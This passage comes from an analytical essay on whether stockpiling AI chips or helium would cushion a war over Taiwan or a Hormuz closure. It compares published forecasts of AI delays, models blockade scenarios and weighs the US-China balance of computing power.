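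As with other stockpiles, private companies would probably hold less than the country needs. A war could also raise the military's demand for AI while stopping the supply of chips. SCSP reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes nearly $30 billion for computing, but the money is meant to replace scattered clusters with integrated infrastructure, not to store chips.

The main objection to storing AI chips is that they lose value as they age. An idle H100 loses nearly $9,000 in value a year. If rented out, it can earn over $15,000 a year and uses about $1,000 of electricity, according to a rough calculation by Epoch AI.

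The LessWrong forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a prediction market that gave a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030, or roughly one in ten each year. At those odds, storing a chip for a year breaks even only if having it when war breaks out is worth an extra $90,000. If an H100's price tripled from the original $34,000, as the price of an H200 server did in mainland China, the owner would gain $68,000, so idle storage would still lose money.

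A war over Taiwan would stop most newer, better chips from arriving. A stored chip would lose value as better ones came out before the war, then probably gain value once the war began. A chip that had been in use would probably gain value too, and its owner would already have had years of use from it.

A government would get more from a reserve if it installed the chips, rented them to companies or researchers, and kept the right to take them back in an emergency. Instead of buying chips, it could also pay cloud companies for the right to use theirs in an emergency. The US military has a similar arrangement with airlines, which commit some of their aircraft for use in a crisis. Both approaches would settle in advance who gets scarce chips, without leaving them idle or pushing up prices for everyone else.

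### Helium and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran in 2026 tested a different kind of reserve, the helium that chip factories use to cool wafers and as an inert gas. After the fighting began at the end of February, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, blocking the Persian Gulf's helium exports, about a third of world supply. In early April South Korea said it had enough helium to last through June, while Samsung and SK Hynix worked to secure more from the United States, according to Epoch AI.

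Experts expected chipmakers to outbid other users if helium ran short. Semiconductor manufacturing accounts for 24% of world helium use, according to one source. If chipmakers kept using the same amount after supply fell by a third, other users would have to cut theirs by about 43%. Hospitals and research laboratories would run short of helium long before the shortage affected Nvidia.

The shortage didn't visibly interrupt AI chip production. TSMC's revenue rose 12% from the first quarter to the second and its factories used slightly more of their capacity, while SK Hynix made record profits in the third quarter. It's unclear how much South Korea's reserve helped, since chipmakers could also pay more and buy elsewhere, but the reserve at least gave them time to arrange new deliveries.

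Helium is awkward to store because the liquid slowly boils away, but it is a much better material for a reserve than AI chips. A chip factory uses helium at a fairly steady rate, so a three-month supply lasts about three months. Stored helium doesn't become obsolete as chips do, and storing it doesn't mean giving up rental income, which for a chip is $15,000 a year. A small, cheap reserve of helium can keep a very valuable factory running, whereas a stockpile of chips has to replace the factory's whole output.

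Taiwan could store more gas, chemicals and spare parts to keep its factories running during a blockade. During the Hormuz episode, gas prices in Asia rose about 70%, which TSMC could afford because electricity costs it less than 3% of its revenue. A full blockade would be a harder test because TSMC couldn't get more fuel by offering a higher price.

### What forecasters include

The LessWrong post argues that AI forecasters have mostly ignored the possibility of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. China might act for its own political reasons before either the Chinese or the American government takes advanced AI seriously. The post predicts that a conflict would slow AI progress but gives no estimate of its own. It doesn't discuss buying chips early, and it mentions existing chips only in a footnote, which suggests that America's larger stock might be an advantage if both sides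 lost their factories.

The post cites two very different estimates of the damage. One report estimates that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A much gloomier forum discussion predicts that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Both estimates concern the supply of new chips, so neither depends on how many chips buyers already have.

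TSMC's experience falls between 20 months and 15 years. The company announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in early 2025, with help from its engineers in Taiwan. TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. That estimate may be too long, because TSMC has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty and Intel and Samsung wouldn't start from nothing. Still, 20 months looks short for replacing TSMC's volume, and 15 years looks long now that Arizona is making some of Nvidia's best dies.

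Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond that year. Together, these estimates imply a 30% chance that war causes the delay. They put the overall probability of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, and removing the risk of war would raise it only to about 0.6%, since the forecast is low mainly because of their other assumptions.

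Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for existing chips, since they expect an invasion to delay AGI only if it comes before the world has built enough hardware. But the supply of hardware has grown enormously since they wrote. They put Nvidia's output in early 2023 at about a million A100s a year, equal to roughly 320,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is equal to 23 million H100s, about seventy times as much. A war now would leave AI companies with far more computing power than they had in early 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also don't include any extra purchases before a war.

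The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention a conflict over Taiwan, according to the LessWrong post. The group's 2026 estimates for Anthropic's pause and for waiting periods concern choices by AI companies, which keep their chips. A reader commenting on another forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, asked the group to revise the computing forecast behind its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, to allow for the loss of Taiwan.

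The amateur simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* models an invasion in November 2026, using the leading American and Chinese companies from *AI 2027*. Both companies keep their existing chips, but neither buys extra chips before the invasion. The invasion cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. The Chinese company matches the American company's total computation about fifteen months later, or after about two years if the US government gives the American company its rivals' chips.

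Those results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions that the Chinese company's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year through the war and that China steals the American company's leading model in January 2027. In the simulation, the theft eliminates the American lead in accumulated computation. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output make fivefold growth look very unlikely.

| Estimate | Counts existing chips? | Counts early buying? |
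|---|---|---|
| 20 months for rivals to catch TSMC | No, it concerns new supply | No |
| 15 years of very low chip output | No, it concerns new supply | No |
| The LessWrong post | In a footnote | No |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Yes, as a condition for delay | No |
| AI Futures Project, overall forecasts | Not for a Taiwan war, which they don't mention | No |
| Simulation based on *AI 2027* | Yes | No |

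### A short blockade and a lasting loss

The earlier example of a buyer with 100 units of computing power partly fills this gap. Without a shock, the buyer would reach 250 units in a year. Suppose it had bought 85 units in the year before the conflict instead of the planned 60, so that it starts with 125. The table shows how late it reaches 250 units in each case. "Normal growth" means that its stock again grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

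| After the conflict begins | Delay without early buying | Delay with early buying |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips for 6 months, then normal growth | 6 months | 3 months |
| No new chips for 20 months, then normal growth | 20 months | 17 months |
| A tenth of the earlier supply for 3 years, then normal growth | 33 months | 30 months |
| A tenth of the earlier supply indefinitely | 15 years | 13 years |

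Early buying removes about half the delay from a short blockade but makes little difference if factories are lost for years. The time saved in the first two rows falls to 1.4 months if the buyer's later purchases don't grow with its stock. The last row is too optimistic in both columns, because most of the original chips would fail long before the buyer reached its target.

A six-month blockade could also do less harm than the table suggests. If TSMC's factories survived and construction elsewhere continued, production might return directly to the level planned for the date when the blockade ended. The buyer would then lose only the chips it would have received during the blockade. Its delay would be 2.7 months without the extra chips and 1.6 months with them.

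The buyer would have a quarter more computing power throughout a complete halt, which may matter more to it than when it reaches 250. It could run a quarter more experiments or serve a quarter more users until supply returned.

Those extra chips take roughly eight months to go from silicon to production use. The simulation's author notes that forecasters first predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine only about five months beforehand. A buyer that waited for a similar warning would be competing with everyone else for chips already being made or delivered. And American companies can't all raise their purchases by two-fifths while packaging lines are full, however early they start.

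### Who would come out ahead

The United States would enter a conflict with far more computing power than China. It has about 14 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.8 million inside China. Chinese companies were also leasing roughly a million abroad when ChinaTalk made its estimate, but they would probably lose access to any they still leased. According to the LessWrong post, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, so Chinese companies would also lose most of their foreign supply.

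But China's own chip factories could keep running. Suppose they made a million H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, while the United States received none. After two years, America's lead would have shrunk from nearly 8:1 to less than 4:1. China would need about twelve years to catch up if no chips failed, or five to six years if a fifth of each country's stock failed every year. American packaging plants should open well before then.

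China would therefore gain on the United States but might not overtake it. Without a war, the American stock would reach about 88 million H100-equivalents after two more years of growing 2.5 times a year, and China would fall much further behind. A war would slow AI in both countries, but the United States would lose more of its expected growth.

A 25% American stockpile, bought early, would be 3.5 million H100-equivalents, as much as China would make in three and a half years at that pace. China has a smaller reserve nearby, reportedly 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. These would add a third to the computing power inside China once Beijing let companies install them.

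China's output could also fall. Its chip factories depend on foreign machines, and a war would give Japan and the Netherlands a strong reason to stop supplying parts and service. If American forces or cyberattacks also disabled the factories, China and the United States would both have to rely on the chips they already had.

### Could stockpiling change the risk of war?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls have weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield", some analysts' hope that China would hesitate to attack an island that makes chips the whole world needs. China now gets few of Taiwan's best chips, while America's lead in AI depends on them. China might therefore see an attack as a way to slow the United States. It would also have a reason to act before factories in Arizona can meet more of America's needs, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect before 2030.

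A visible stockpile would create the same mixed incentives for China. Once American companies had the chips, losing Taiwan's supply would hurt them less, so China would have less to gain from an attack. But while they were still buying, China would have a reason to act sooner. Stockpiling chips would leave China less time to respond than building factories would, because a company with spare power can install chips within months.

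The effect is probably small either way. A stockpile that shortens a delay by about three months is unlikely to outweigh the political motives that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider most important. They also see strong reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about whether the military is ready.

A stockpile might matter more in a blockade, which China could use to demand concessions such as looser export controls. American negotiators could hold out longer if AI companies weren't yet short of computing power. But a shortage of AI chips would be only part of the pressure on the negotiators. A 2022 industry report cited by TechSpot forecast an 11% fall in US economic output if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, and a reserve of AI chips wouldn't help companies that make cars or phones.

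For now, a chip stockpile could do little to make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan, though Taiwan might worry that it would. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, so American companies will need the island for a long time, however many chips they store.

China's chip purchases could hint at its plans, since China is the one buyer that might know the date of an attack in advance. A government expecting to lose foreign chips soon would normally let its companies buy as many as they could, but Beijing has limited their H200 orders. This is only weak evidence against an imminent attack, because Beijing may care more about building up its own chip industry.
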